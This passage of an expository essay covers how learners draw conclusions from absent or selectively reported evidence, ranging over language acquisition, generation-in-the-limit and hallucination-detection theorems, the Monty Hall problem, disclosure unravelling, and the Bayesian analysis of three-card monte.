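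They then tested 24 infants aged about 18 months. Each infant saw an object, such as a yellow bottle, while a voice named it, and then saw a yellow bottle and a blue one side by side. Infants who heard a neutral question looked longer at the blue bottle, which was new. Those who heard "Do you see another one?" looked longer at the yellow bottle. In a control experiment, infants who heard "another bottle" showed no preference for yellow, which suggests that those who heard "another one" had understood "one" as "yellow bottle". Lidz and colleagues concluded that infants must have innate knowledge of the grammar of "one", because they couldn't have learned it from what they hear.

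Regier and Gahl (2004), in *Learning the unlearnable*, replied that sentences compatible with both meanings can still favour one of them. If "one" meant "ball", it should sometimes refer to a ball of another colour, and it never does. Their model considers four possible grammatical analyses. Only one of them makes "one" mean "red ball", and all four start with a probability of 25%. If balls come in two colours, the probability of the correct analysis after n examples is

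1 / (1 + 3 × (1/2)ⁿ)

This reaches 91% after five examples. More colours would make learning faster. The recordings contained 31 suitable sentences in 164 hours, so a child would hear five in about 26 hours of conversation.

These figures depend on the assumption that if "one" meant "ball", half of its uses would refer to a ball that isn't red. But people may talk about similar toys together. If 90% of the balls they referred to would be red even if "one" meant "ball", five examples would raise the probability only from 25% to 36%, and it would take 33 to reach 91%. That is about 175 hours of conversation, still a small part of a childhood. If all the balls in the house were red, the child would learn nothing from these sentences.

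Regier and Gahl acknowledge that their model has a perfect memory and only four hypotheses, and that it wrongly assumes "one" always refers to the same part of the phrase. In other sentences, "one" can mean just "ball". This flexibility is also a problem for the nativist account, because a grammar that allows both readings doesn't explain why the infants preferred the yellow bottle. Gualmini argues in *On that one poverty of the stimulus argument* that the innate knowledge proposed by Lidz and colleagues doesn't explain their own results.

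In a later nativist reply to Regier and Gahl, *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lasnik and Lidz (2016) agree that a learner might discover a grammatical restriction from missing evidence. But they argue that the learner must already be able to represent sentences with and without the restriction, and to keep track of the relevant cases. The set of hypotheses the learner considers must come from somewhere, and they think much of it is innate.

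They support this with research on pronouns. In "He ate pizza while the Ninja Turtle danced", "he" can't be the Ninja Turtle. Three-year-olds know this in both English and Russian, and the restriction seems to exist in every language. Russian also has its own restriction. In a sentence like "While he danced, the Ninja Turtle ate pizza", "he" can't be the Ninja Turtle if the Russian word for "while" is *poka*. Russian children don't seem to know this at three, but they do by five. Lasnik and Lidz note that this pattern would make sense if the universal restriction were innate and children learned the Russian one from missing evidence. It would also make sense if children had more opportunities to learn the universal one.

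### How often should a missing sentence have occurred?

Similarly, English speakers say "She told him the story" but avoid "She explained him the story". Zhao (2026), in *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence*, distinguishes three reasons a learner might never hear a form like this. The grammar may forbid it, there may be few occasions to express its meaning, or speakers may prefer another wording.

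Let q be the probability that an occasion calls for a given meaning, and r the probability that a speaker then uses a particular form to express it, if the grammar permits that form. The probability that the form never appears in n independent occasions is (1 − qr)ⁿ if it is permitted and 1 if it is forbidden, so its absence gives a likelihood ratio of (1 − qr)ⁿ for permitted to forbidden.

A form that initially seems more plausible than another can become the less plausible of the two when neither appears. In Zhao's example, one form has a 90% chance of being permitted and, if permitted, should appear on 30% of occasions. Another has a 60% chance of being permitted but should appear on only 4%. After six occasions without either, the probabilities that they are permitted are about 51% and 54%, respectively.

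Counting how often a form appears can reveal only the product qr, where q is how often its meaning comes up and r is how often the speaker then chooses that form. If a form appears on 21% of occasions, its meaning may come up 35% of the time and the speaker may choose the form in 60% of those cases, or the figures may be 70% and 30%. To tell these possibilities apart, the learner has to notice when the meaning comes up.

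Zhao also proves that a given number of omissions is stronger evidence when they come from several independent contexts. Suppose half of all speakers would use a permitted form half the time and the rest would never use it. The chance of not hearing it on four occasions is 53% with the same speaker each time, but 32% with four different speakers. The chance is higher with the same speaker because one person's habits can explain all four omissions.

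Zhao reanalysed experiments in which adults and children learned artificial languages. Learners were more reluctant to use a familiar word in a new construction if they had heard it in another construction with the same meaning. This fits the theory, because hearing the alternative shows that the missing form could have been used. Among 399 participants, ratings of the missing forms also helped predict what they would say, but raised the probability assigned to each choice by only about 4% on average. These experiments didn't test the prediction about different contexts.

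### Producing valid strings without knowing the rule

A learner may not need to name the rule. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's adversary but asked the learner only to produce new strings from the target. The learner succeeds if, after some finite point, every string it produces belongs to the target and has not yet appeared in the text.

Sequences of evenly spaced whole numbers illustrate the difference between identifying a rule and finding new examples that follow it. Some of these sequences have a smallest member, while others extend forever in both directions. No learner can identify every sequence in this class, because an adversary can keep revealing smaller numbers whenever the learner guesses the smallest. But a learner that has seen 10 and 13 can infer that 16, 19, 22 and so on must belong to the target, whichever sequence it is.

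Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable class of infinite languages. A learner can fail, however, if it simply generates from the first language on a numbered list that fits the text. If an earlier language contains the whole target, no valid string will ever rule it out, and the learner may keep producing strings from it that are not in the target.

Their solution uses what they call critical languages. A language is critical if it fits the text so far and is contained in every earlier language on the list that also fits. At step t, the learner finds the last critical language among the first t and produces an unseen string from it.

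Suppose the target is number 40 on the list. Each of the first 39 languages either contains the whole target or lacks at least one of its strings. A language that lacks a string drops out when that string appears. Once all such languages have dropped out, the target remains critical forever. Any critical language further down the list must lie inside the target. So once those languages are gone and the learner has reached step 40, it generates from the target or from a language inside it.

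The drawback is that the learner may produce only a narrow part of the target. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a later algorithm that can cover at least half of any target in a countable class, measured by density along a fixed ordering of the strings. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the adversary's examples may use up the other half. Covering the whole target is as hard as identifying it.

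A learner can sometimes cover more of the target if it is allowed occasional errors. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) considers texts that reveal only part of the target. When they reveal almost none of it, a learner that must eventually stop making errors cannot guarantee covering more than a tiny fraction of the target, but a learner that may keep making errors at a rate that shrinks towards zero can cover nearly all of it.

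Some uncountable classes, which are too large for a numbered list, are harder still. Panigrahi and colleagues proved that a learner can handle some of them only if it is allowed to keep making errors forever. For one class, an adversary can prevent any given learner from ever producing a correct string.

### Detecting false outputs

A learner that generates valid strings may be unable to confirm that they are valid. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied a detector that sees a sequence of true statements and can check whether a language model would produce any given statement. The detector must eventually settle on the right answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement (a hallucination).

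They proved that hallucination detection is possible for a countable class exactly when identification is possible. If the detector can identify the set of true statements, it can compare the model's outputs with that set. The other half of the proof turns a detector into an identifier. For each candidate language that fits the text, the learner runs the detector on a hypothetical model that produces everything in that language. The detector eventually flags every candidate larger than the target, and the text eventually rules out every candidate that lacks part of the target. The learner guesses the first candidate that fits the text and isn't flagged.

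Karbasi and colleagues give the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on as an example where detection is impossible. This seems to be a mistake, because each of these languages has a tell-tale, so their theorem implies that detection is possible. The evenly spaced sequences are a better example. A learner can generate from any of them, but no detector that sees only valid numbers can reliably check the learner's output.

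With labelled false statements, detection is possible for every countable class. The detector classifies the model as reliable until it finds a labelled falsehood that the model would produce. Any such falsehood eventually appears in the data. If none exists, the detector's answer is correct from the start, though the data can never confirm it.

Karbasi and colleagues see this as support for training language models with human feedback. The theorem shows the value of labelled errors, and they say it also holds for randomly generated examples. But the theorem requires a detector to decide correctly, for every language in the class, whether a model ever hallucinates. It doesn't rule out a detector that catches most false statements, which could still be useful. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could tell if the proportion of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

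Negative evidence can also be less explicit than a label. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that sees pairs of strings and knows that exactly one in each pair is valid, but not which one. Such pairs can be less informative than valid strings alone. If the language is either the even numbers or the odd numbers, a single valid number identifies it, but the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on fit both.

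Pairs can be better when the data contain errors. Suppose every string is valid except one, and the learner has to find the exception. A text of supposedly valid strings with just one mistake can list every string, so the learner has no way to pick out the exception. Every correct pair, however, must include the exception, because it is the only invalid string. The learner can therefore find it by counting how many pairs leave out each string, even if finitely many pairs are wrong.

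## How should a learner update when someone else chooses what it sees?

Unlike most people talking to a child, a salesman may well choose what he says in order to mislead. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines someone trying to sell a closed box that may contain a diamond. The seller can't lie, but he doesn't have to mention everything he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have one. A seller with enough facts to choose from can make the buyer believe almost anything if she treats each fact as if she had come across it herself.

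Facts like these are filtered evidence, meaning true facts selected by someone with an interest in what the learner concludes. (A speaker who may also state falsehoods poses a different problem.) Yudkowsky's answer is that the buyer should update on the event that the seller told her about the stamp, and not just on the stamp. If the speaker never lies, the likelihood ratio of being shown E is

[P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(shown E | E and H) / P(shown E | E and not H)]

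The first factor is the ordinary likelihood ratio. The second depends on the reporting rule and compares how likely the speaker was to show E under each hypothesis, given that E was true. A learner who updates on E alone assumes that the second factor is 1.

Yudkowsky's main example is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. The right conclusion depends on how the speaker chose what to report.

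| Speaker's rule | Likelihood ratio for a coin that favours heads | Probability that it favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses three tosses in advance and reports them however they land | 8 : 1 | 89% |
| Reports three heads, chosen at random, if there are at least three | 1.4 : 1 | 59% |
| Reports every head and no tails | 1 : 16 | 6% |

*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Davis, 2019) works out the first and last cases. Each head is twice as likely from a coin that favours heads, so three heads on tosses chosen in advance favour that coin by 2³, or 8 to 1. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven tosses must have been tails, and the ratio becomes 2³ to 2⁷, or 1 to 16. Under the middle rule, the speaker can usually find three heads with either coin. In ten tosses, a coin that favours heads lands heads at least three times 99.7% of the time, and one that favours tails does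 so 70% of the time.

A speaker can influence an experiment without filtering its results. Suppose the speaker keeps tossing until there have been three more heads than tails, then reports every toss. The ratio is still 8 to 1, because the decision to stop depended only on tosses the listener also knows about. Given those tosses, stopping was equally likely under both hypotheses.

### The Monty Hall problem

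On a game show, a prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks door 1. The host, Monty Hall, opens door 3, which has nothing behind it, and offers to let the player switch to door 2. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities* (2003), mention that this puzzle reportedly drew more responses than any other in Marilyn vos Savant's magazine column.

Doors 1 and 2 were equally likely to begin with, and many people wrongly conclude that they still are. In 600 games where the player picks door 1, suppose the prize is behind each door 200 times. The host knows where the prize is and always opens an empty door that the player didn't pick, so he opens door 3 in all 200 games where the prize is behind door 2. When the prize is behind door 1, both other doors are empty, and if he chooses between them at random, he opens door 3 in 100 games. He therefore opens door 3 in 300 games, and switching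 to door 2 wins 200 of them.

A host who doesn't know where the prize is and opens door 2 or door 3 at random opens door 3 in 100 games for each position of the prize. He reveals the prize in 100 of those 300 games. In the other 200, door 3 is empty and the prize is behind door 1 half the time, so switching makes no difference.

| Host's rule | Chance of opening door 3 and finding it empty, if the prize is behind door 1 | The same, if the prize is behind door 2 | Chance that switching wins |
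|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens an empty door the player didn't pick, choosing at random if there are two | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Opens door 2 or 3 at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always opens an empty door the player didn't pick, and prefers door 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Opens an empty door only if the player has picked the prize | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The player learns little when the host in the third row opens door 3, but if he opens door 2, the prize must be behind door 3. If a host always opens an empty door that the player didn't pick, switching is never worse than staying, and always switching wins two-thirds of all games.

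### When the simple update is correct

Grünwald and Halpern asked when a learner can ignore the reporting rule. In their setting, the learner hears a true message that narrows the possibilities down to some set U. The simple update, which they call naive, rules out everything outside U and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. This is correct if the message was equally likely for every possibility w that it leaves open:

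P(told U | w) = P(told U | w′) for all w and w′ in U

Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, and Rubin's "missing at random" is a special case of it. When the condition holds, the chance of hearing the message cancels out of Bayes' rule. The host who opens a door at random meets the condition, but the host who always avoids the prize doesn't, because he is twice as likely to open door 3 when the prize is behind door 2 as when it is behind door 1.

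*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which someone rolls a fair die and announces either that the result is between 1 and 4 or that it is between 3 and 6. If the result is 3 or 4, both statements are true, and the speaker picks one at random. A listener who hears "between 1 and 4" should assign a probability of 1/3 each to 1 and 2, and 1/6 each to 3 and 4, because a 1 or a 2 always leads to this announcement, while a 3 or a 4 leads to it only half the time. Simply ruling out 5 and 6 and treating the remaining numbers as equally likely would wrongly give each a probability of 1/4. No other way of choosing between the two statements would make this simple update correct for both of them.

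Grünwald and Halpern show the same thing with an older puzzle. Of three prisoners, A, B and C, two will die, and A doesn't know which. He asks the jailer to name a prisoner other than himself who will die. The simple update lowers A's own chance of dying from 2/3 to 1/2, whichever name he hears. This can't be right, because conservation of expected evidence doesn't allow both possible answers to lower the probability. If the jailer chooses at random when B and C will both die, A's chance stays at 2/3.

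The simple update is guaranteed to be correct only when the possible messages never overlap. If there are exactly two messages and they overlap, the update can't be correct for both unless the learner already knows whether the truth lies in the overlap. Learners can avoid the problem by choosing the question themselves. If the player asks the host "Is the prize behind door 3?" and he must answer truthfully, the possible answers don't overlap, so a "no" leaves doors 1 and 2 equally likely.

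Learners usually can't test the condition from the messages alone. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any frequencies of messages are compatible with it. For example, a player might have a record of which doors Monty opened over many years but not of where the prizes were. If the prize had never been behind the door the player picked, the record could look the same and the simple update would have been correct. Grünwald and Halpern respond that compatibility means little if it requires ruling out something the learner had good reason to think possible.

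### Why silence can reveal everything

A learner who doesn't know the reporting rule may still know what the speaker wants. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith describes students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Each student can show an employer a genuine transcript or show nothing, and wants the employer to think their grades are as high as possible.

Suppose at first that only students with averages above 3.8 show their transcripts. The others average 2.9, so the employer assumes that any student who withholds a transcript has a 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 would now do better to show theirs. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 have the same reason to show their transcripts. The average of those still withholding then falls to 2.225, then to about 2.11, halving its distance from 2.0 each time. Economists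 call this unravelling.

This process continues until the employer assumes that a silent student has the lowest possible grade, 2.0. If the employer assumed a higher grade, G, every student above G would disclose. The silent students would then have grades between 2.0 and G, with an average below G. The employer would be overestimating them, so only an assumption of 2.0 is consistent with how the students behave.

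Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them will, in equilibrium, reveal everything relevant, even facts he would have preferred to hide. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "a strategy of extreme skepticism" and assumes that any missing information is as bad for the product as it could be, so the salesman gains nothing by withholding it. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

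This depends on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only some of the facts. If a salesman has ten test results and can show three, there is an equilibrium in which he shows the best three. The buyer then assumes the other seven are no better than the worst of the three shown. The cherry-picked results are still informative because the buyer knows how many results there were and how the salesman picked them.

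Unravelling also stops early if disclosure is costly. If showing a transcript costs a student as much as 0.2 grade points are worth, students below 2.4 stay silent. The employer correctly assumes that these students average 2.2, so a student with a 2.3 would gain only 0.1 points by showing the transcript, which is less than the cost.

### When the sender may have nothing to disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. In Smith's presentation of Dye's model, some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none, so a silent manager may be hiding bad news or may have no news.

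Let p be the chance that a sender has nothing to disclose, μ the average value among all senders, and F(T) the share of senders whose value is below T. Senders with information disclose it if its value is above T, where T is also the value that receivers place on silence:

T = [pμ + (1 − p) × F(T) × (average value below T)] / [p + (1 − p) × F(T)]

Suppose 20% of the students have no transcript, for reasons unrelated to their grades. The equation then gives a T of about 2.62. Out of 1,000 students, 200 have no transcript and average 3.0, while 247 hide grades that average 2.31. Together these 447 students average 2.62, so the employer's estimate is right for the group, but it is too high for most of those hiding their grades and too low for most of those without transcripts.

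Even a few students without transcripts have a noticeable effect. If only 1% lack one, T is 2.18, and the bottom 9% of those who have a transcript can hide it. Smith also cites a result that the equilibrium rule makes silent students look worst among all the rules students could use to decide when to disclose. An employer who knows p and the spread of grades can therefore find the right value by assuming the worst rule, without knowing how students think.

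The model seems to fit drug companies better than routine earnings forecasts. Investors may not know whether a clinical trial has produced results yet, but managers nearly always know something about their own company's earnings. Smith also notes that managers disclose bad news more often than models like these predict. They may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits.

### Are people sceptical enough?

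Unravelling happens only if receivers are sceptical about silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. The receivers' actions and stated beliefs suggested that, without repeated feedback, many weren't sceptical enough.

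This resembles Enke's finding that many people ignored the players they couldn't see. It also gives senders a reason to stay quiet. Suppose every student has a transcript, but half of all employers assume that a silent student is average, with a 3.0, and the other half work out the truth. If students care about the average employer's opinion, everyone below 2.67 stays silent. These students average 2.33, so the employers who assume a 3.0 overestimate them by 0.67 points. An article on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what a company's silence means.

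Jin and colleagues observed the problem when feedback was lacking, so people may still be able to learn to be sceptical when they get feedback. But buyers often lack feedback outside the laboratory too, since someone who buys an ordinary product may never find out what the seller left out.

### Withheld test scores

A college that announces how it selects students has to consider how applicants will respond. Many American applicants take two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, and can report just one. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020) studied a college that has complete records of past applicants but can't tell whether a new applicant who reports one score took only one test or is hiding the other result.

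In their example, each score is either high or low. If everyone reported honestly, the college would accept applicants with a high SAT score, as well as those who took only the ACT and did well. It would reject anyone with a low SAT score, even if their ACT score was high. But applicants with a low SAT score and a high ACT score can hide the SAT score and look exactly like those who took only the ACT and did well, so the college has to accept both groups or reject both. Suppose 10 applicants took only the ACT and deserve a place, while 15 have a low SAT score and a high ACT score and don't. Accepting both groups leads to 15 mistakes and rejecting both leads to 10, so the college should reject both, even though this is unfair to the 10 who deserve a place.

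The difficulty arises only because some applicants took just one test. If they had all taken both, the college could reject anyone who left out a score, so nobody would leave one out. Unravelling works the same way. The 10 applicants who took only the ACT are like the students with no transcript, because people who are withholding a result can pass for people who have none.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a selection rule truthful if leaving out information never improves an applicant's result. They proved that for any rule that applicants can exploit, there is a truthful rule that leads to the same decisions. The college can therefore consider only truthful rules without losing any accuracy. They developed three ways to find one:

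- MINCUT finds the rule with the fewest mistakes, provided that it never accepts an incomplete application while rejecting a fuller version of it. It is optimal if the college knows exactly how common each kind of applicant is. With limited data, it can produce complicated rules that work badly on new applicants.
- Hill-climbing trains several classifiers, each of which needs a particular set of scores and rejects anyone who hasn't supplied them all. Applicants get the best result from any classifier they qualify for, so an extra score can only help.
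- The third method adapts logistic regression, a standard technique that adds up weighted scores. It gives every score a positive value and doesn't allow negative weights, so leaving one out can't raise the total.

In experiments on real data sets, hill-climbing was the most reliable method when there were few pieces of information about each person. The other two methods did better when many of those few pieces were categories or grouped values. The adapted logistic regression performed best when there were many pieces of information.

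### When the learner is wrong about the rule

A learner who knows the reporting rule can correct for it, but one who assumes the wrong rule may do worse than one who hears nothing. Davis imagines 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. About 100 land tails, so a dishonest reporter has plenty of true examples to pick. A listener who takes these for a fair sample will become almost certain that the coin favours tails. Davis concludes that blatant cherry-picking is the best kind, because listeners can allow for it.

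Uncertainty about the speaker's rule for choosing what to report can remove most of the information in a report. Suppose the listener in Yudkowsky's example thinks the speaker is equally likely to have picked three tosses at random in advance or to be reporting every head. The probability that the coin favours heads is 89% under the first rule and 6% under the second. A listener who takes both rules into account arrives at 51%, and so learns almost nothing about the coin from three reported heads.

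Comparing reports from several people can help. If one person reports far more tails than everyone else, listeners can allow for that person's bias. Comparison is less useful if everyone faces the same pressure, as in a community that punishes members for mentioning facts that favour its opponents. Opposed biases are more helpful, because if one speaker reports every head and another reports every tail, listeners get the full record. Yudkowsky notes that courts rely on a similar idea when they hear from both sides, though many questions have more than two sides.

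He also warns against dismissing every unwelcome fact as filtered. Someone who already knows the best arguments for their own side learns nothing new when an opponent leaves them out. The opponent's facts still count as evidence, just as a blue stamp still makes a diamond more likely. A person hearing about an issue for the first time, from one side only, has more reason to be suspicious.

There might be a limit to how much someone can mislead a learner by cherry-picking data. An informal conjecture, so far unproven, is that the learner can correct for the selection by subtracting the length of the sample's shortest description from the evidence the sample would provide if it were unfiltered. Both are measured in bits, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds. The remainder, apart from a small constant, should count as evidence even if an adversary chose the sample.

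For example, suppose a speaker tosses Yudkowsky's coin 2,000 times and shows the listener 100 tosses, of which 70 were heads. If the tosses were unfiltered, they would provide 70 − 30 = 40 bits of evidence that the coin favours heads. But it takes about 568 bits to specify an arbitrary set of 100 tosses out of 2,000, so no evidence is left. Even a coin that favours tails would give the speaker about 667 heads to choose from. If the 100 tosses were consecutive, specifying where they began would take only about 11 bits, leaving 29 bits of evidence, or odds of more than 500 million to 1.

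The second case is plausible because a coin that favours tails would produce a run like this less than once in six billion sets of 2,000 tosses. But the conjecture can't hold for every adversary. A speaker who knew which coin it was might mention such a run only if the coin favoured tails. A listener who knew this should conclude that the coin favours tails, however unlikely the run. The conjecture therefore needs at least some assumption about what the speaker would have done if the coin had favoured heads.

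### Can a learner calculate the right update?

In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski argues that updating on what a speaker chose to report can be impossible for any computer, even when the speaker's rule is simple. The argument concerns a listener who hears an endless series of statements and meets four conditions:

- It gives some probability to the speaker listing any set of statements that a program could list.
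- It believes that the speaker is honest, so P(X | the speaker claims X) = 1.
- Its beliefs are minimally consistent, in that P(X) + P(not X) is never more than 1.
- A program can calculate its beliefs.

Suppose the speaker is listing everything that follows from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and the listener gave this hypothesis some probability at the start. Because the hypothesis predicts the speaker's statements correctly, its probability eventually rises above 50%. The listener then thinks each theorem will more likely than not appear on the list eventually. Since it also believes that whatever the speaker says is true, it must immediately give every theorem a probability above 50%, including theorems the speaker won't reach for a million years.

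The third condition requires any statement that the axioms disprove to have a probability below 50%. A program that could calculate the listener's beliefs could therefore separate the statements that the axioms prove from those they disprove. Logicians have shown that no program can do this for every such statement, so the four conditions can't all hold. Demski labeled the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and only sketched a proof. Demski was also unsure whether the first condition needed to be slightly stronger, though one commenter argued that it was strong enough.

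One commenter raised an objection about honesty: the second condition covers everything the speaker will ever say, so it isn't surprising that it causes problems. The listener could instead assume that the speaker's statements over the next 1,000 steps are true. The listener would also need hypotheses that predict only some of what it sees, which standard Bayesian learners don't have. The reply was that such a listener couldn't consider that the speaker might be perfectly honest. Demski also accepts that a listener could avoid the result by never treating any observation as certain, and doesn't find this appealing but has no strong argument against it.

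Another commenter doubted that the argument was about filtering. They thought the difficulty came from expecting the listener to work out everything that an endless process will eventually produce, and that it would arise whether or not the speaker was honest. Demski partly agreed, saying that the idea had come from thinking about filtered evidence but that, as research, it would be better presented as a limit on how a program can assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

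This objection seems right to me as a description of the proof, which never uses the speaker's motives or anything the speaker leaves out.

The problem also doesn't arise in the coin and Monty Hall examples, since each has only a few possibilities to check. Demski concedes that the usual Bayesian method still seems compelling in practice, and has no realistic example of it failing.

The right update can be hard to calculate even when the speaker follows a rule that any listener can understand. For example, a speaker might multiply two secret prime numbers and announce the product. Anyone who knew the primes could predict the announcement at once, but finding the primes from the product can take far longer.

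## What can a player learn at a three-card monte table?

An honest game of three-card monte is simple enough for a program to learn from scratch. *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (Talvitie and Singh, 2014) uses a version with an ace and two other cards, in which the ace starts in the middle. At each step the player can turn over a card or watch. If they watch, the dealer either swaps two cards in plain view or asks for a guess. The player wins a point for a correct guess and loses one for guessing wrong, failing to guess, or turning over a card too early.

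The player only has to remember where the ace is. Suppose it starts in the middle. If the dealer swaps the left and middle cards, the ace moves to the left. Swapping the middle and right cards then leaves it there, and swapping the left and right cards moves it to the right. A model with three states, one for each position, can track the ace perfectly. Three states are enough even if the dealer chooses swaps in a complicated way, because the player sees each swap and doesn't have to predict it.

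Standard methods are designed to predict everything the player will see, including the dealer's next swap. In Talvitie and Singh's experiment, the dealer swapped the pair of cards it had swapped least often so far half the time, swapped one of the other pairs at random 40% of the time, and asked for a guess the remaining 10%. Predicting its next move is very hard because it requires a running count of how often each pair has been swapped, and the counts can grow without limit.

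Talvitie and Singh's method predicts only whether each card would be the ace if the player turned it over. The learner begins by acting at random. It records how often each card turns out to be the ace after a given sequence of events, groups the sequences that lead to the same predictions, and learns how each swap leads from one group to another. Talvitie and Singh trained it on sequences of 10 steps and averaged the results over 20 trials. With enough data, its predictions had no errors, and a player using them did as well as one that knew where the ace was. A standard model with 30 hidden states predicted poorly, and a player relying on it lost more often than it won.

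This program received each swap as a symbol. Following the cards from video is harder for a computer. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, tested AI models on 50 videos of cup games and 50 of card games modelled on three-card monte, each with five swaps. All the existing models were right about one time in three, no better than guessing, and some described swaps that never happened.

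By November 2026, leading models could solve the short games if they reasoned in writing first. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 got every card game right this way, but only 34% of cup games with 16 swaps. The researchers also built a model that updates an internal memory as the video plays, much as the three-state model does. It solved all the short games and 91% of the 16-swap cup games without writing anything before its answer. An otherwise similar model without this memory lost track of the ball after about ten swaps.

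These learners could trust their feedback. In Talvitie and Singh's game, a card always shows its true face when the player turns it over, and Ye and colleagues trained their model on the ball's true positions. If a dealer secretly replaced the ace whenever a player turned it over, a player using Talvitie and Singh's method would learn that no card ever wins, however the cards are swapped. The method's model would shrink to a single state and correctly predict what the player sees. The method would fail against a dealer who played fairly during training and started cheating when money was at stake.

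### How the con works

Pagat's *Three Card Monte*, a page on a card-game reference site, describes the street version as a swindle run by a team. The dealer handles the cards, usually a queen and two others. Shills pretend to be ordinary players, a roper brings in victims, a lookout watches for the police, and a "muscle man" deals with anyone who complains.

The main trick is in how the dealer throws the cards. The dealer holds two cards in one hand, the upper one between thumb and forefinger and the lower one between thumb and middle finger. Players expect the lower card to drop first, but the dealer's forefinger pushes out the upper one. A player who has followed the queen until then will follow the wrong card afterwards.

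In another version, a shill bends a corner of the queen while the dealer seems to be looking away. The player now feels sure of winning. During the next throw, the dealer straightens the queen's corner and bends another card's. The player bets on the bent card and loses, and can't easily complain without admitting an attempt to cheat.

If a player picks the queen, the dealer can accept a shill's bet on a different card and say that only one bet is allowed. The dealer can also switch the cards while the player is distracted, or have someone knock over the table and cancel the round.

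Accounts differ on whether victims ever win. In the French version described on Pagat, the dealer lets them win the first few deals. According to other accounts, a real monte team never needs to let victims win, because the shills' wins are enough to attract people. The statistician Briggs (2021), in *Solution To The Kind-Hearted Magician*, puts the chance of winning at 0 and says any winner is a plant, although he allows that a dealer occasionally slips up.

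*The durability of misdirection* (Jung, 2016) tested how well sleight of hand works against people watching closely. Students saw 14 videos of a magician shuffling three cards. In half of them, the magician secretly switched the queen with another card. After each shuffle, the students picked a card, rated their confidence and then saw where the queen was. The 16 students with usable data found it in 87.5% of the fair rounds and 8% of the rigged ones. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.5 in fair rounds and 3.8 in rigged ones.

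The students knew they were watching magic tricks and saw the correct answer every time, but they kept picking the card they had followed. Jung calls this a failure to adapt, and says people often blame such losses on a fast shuffle or a lapse of attention. But the students had little reason to pick differently. Unless they could tell which rounds were rigged, the card they had followed was their best guess, because it was the queen about half the time and each of the other two was the queen about a quarter of the time. Picking another card would have been better only if more than two-thirds of the rounds had been rigged. Watching the magician's hands, as Jung suggests, might have helped, since every switch happened on screen.

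Knowing how a trick works seems to help people spot it. *Magic and cognition* (De Lucas and Duñabeitia, 2026), a review of 55 studies, describes early experiments that found this effect. But Pagat warns readers that knowing the trick is no reason to play, and the dealer may refuse a bet from a player who sees through the throw. The dealer's talk may matter less than it seems. Popular Science's *All that magician chitchat?* reports an experiment in which viewers followed a card equally well whether the performer told a story about the cards, an unrelated story or no story.

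### Losing, and watching strangers win

Suppose a player can follow the queen well enough to win 60% of rounds at an honest table, but wins none at a crooked one. Each loss is 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as likely if the dealer is cheating as if the dealer is honest. Five losses in a row multiply the odds of cheating by 2.5⁵, or about 98. A player who began by giving cheating a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, ends with odds of about 98 to 9, or a probability of about 92%.

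A dealer who let this player win at first would badly mislead them. The player assumes that crooked dealers never lose, so a single win would convince them that the dealer was honest, and no number of later losses could change their mind. A player who knew that some crooked dealers always let people win the first two rounds would treat two opening wins as evidence of such a dealer, because an honest table produces them only 36% of the time.

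A stranger's win raises the same problem. A player who hasn't thought of shills would take it to rule out cheating. Suppose instead that the player realises the other bettors at a crooked table would all be shills. If the player expects shills to win 70% of the time, and ordinary players at an honest table to win 60%, each win slightly supports cheating, with a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17. Seeing strangers win seven bets out of ten would raise the player's suspicion of cheating from 10% to 12%.

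The team controls how often the shills win, so it effectively sets the reporting rule. If the shills won exactly 60% of the time, their results would look the same as those at an honest table, and the player would learn nothing about the dealer from watching them.

A player can also watch and silently guess where the queen is. These guesses will often be right, because the dealer has no reason to cheat while only shills are betting. They are good evidence of how well the player can follow the cards, but not of whether the dealer is honest, since a crooked dealer would play these rounds fairly too.

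This kind of practice does make later losses more informative. If a player expects to win 90% of honest rounds, each loss is ten times as likely at a crooked table as at an honest one. Two losses multiply the odds of cheating by 100, about as much as five losses do for the player who expects to win 60%. This assumes an honest dealer wouldn't shuffle faster once the player bet money.

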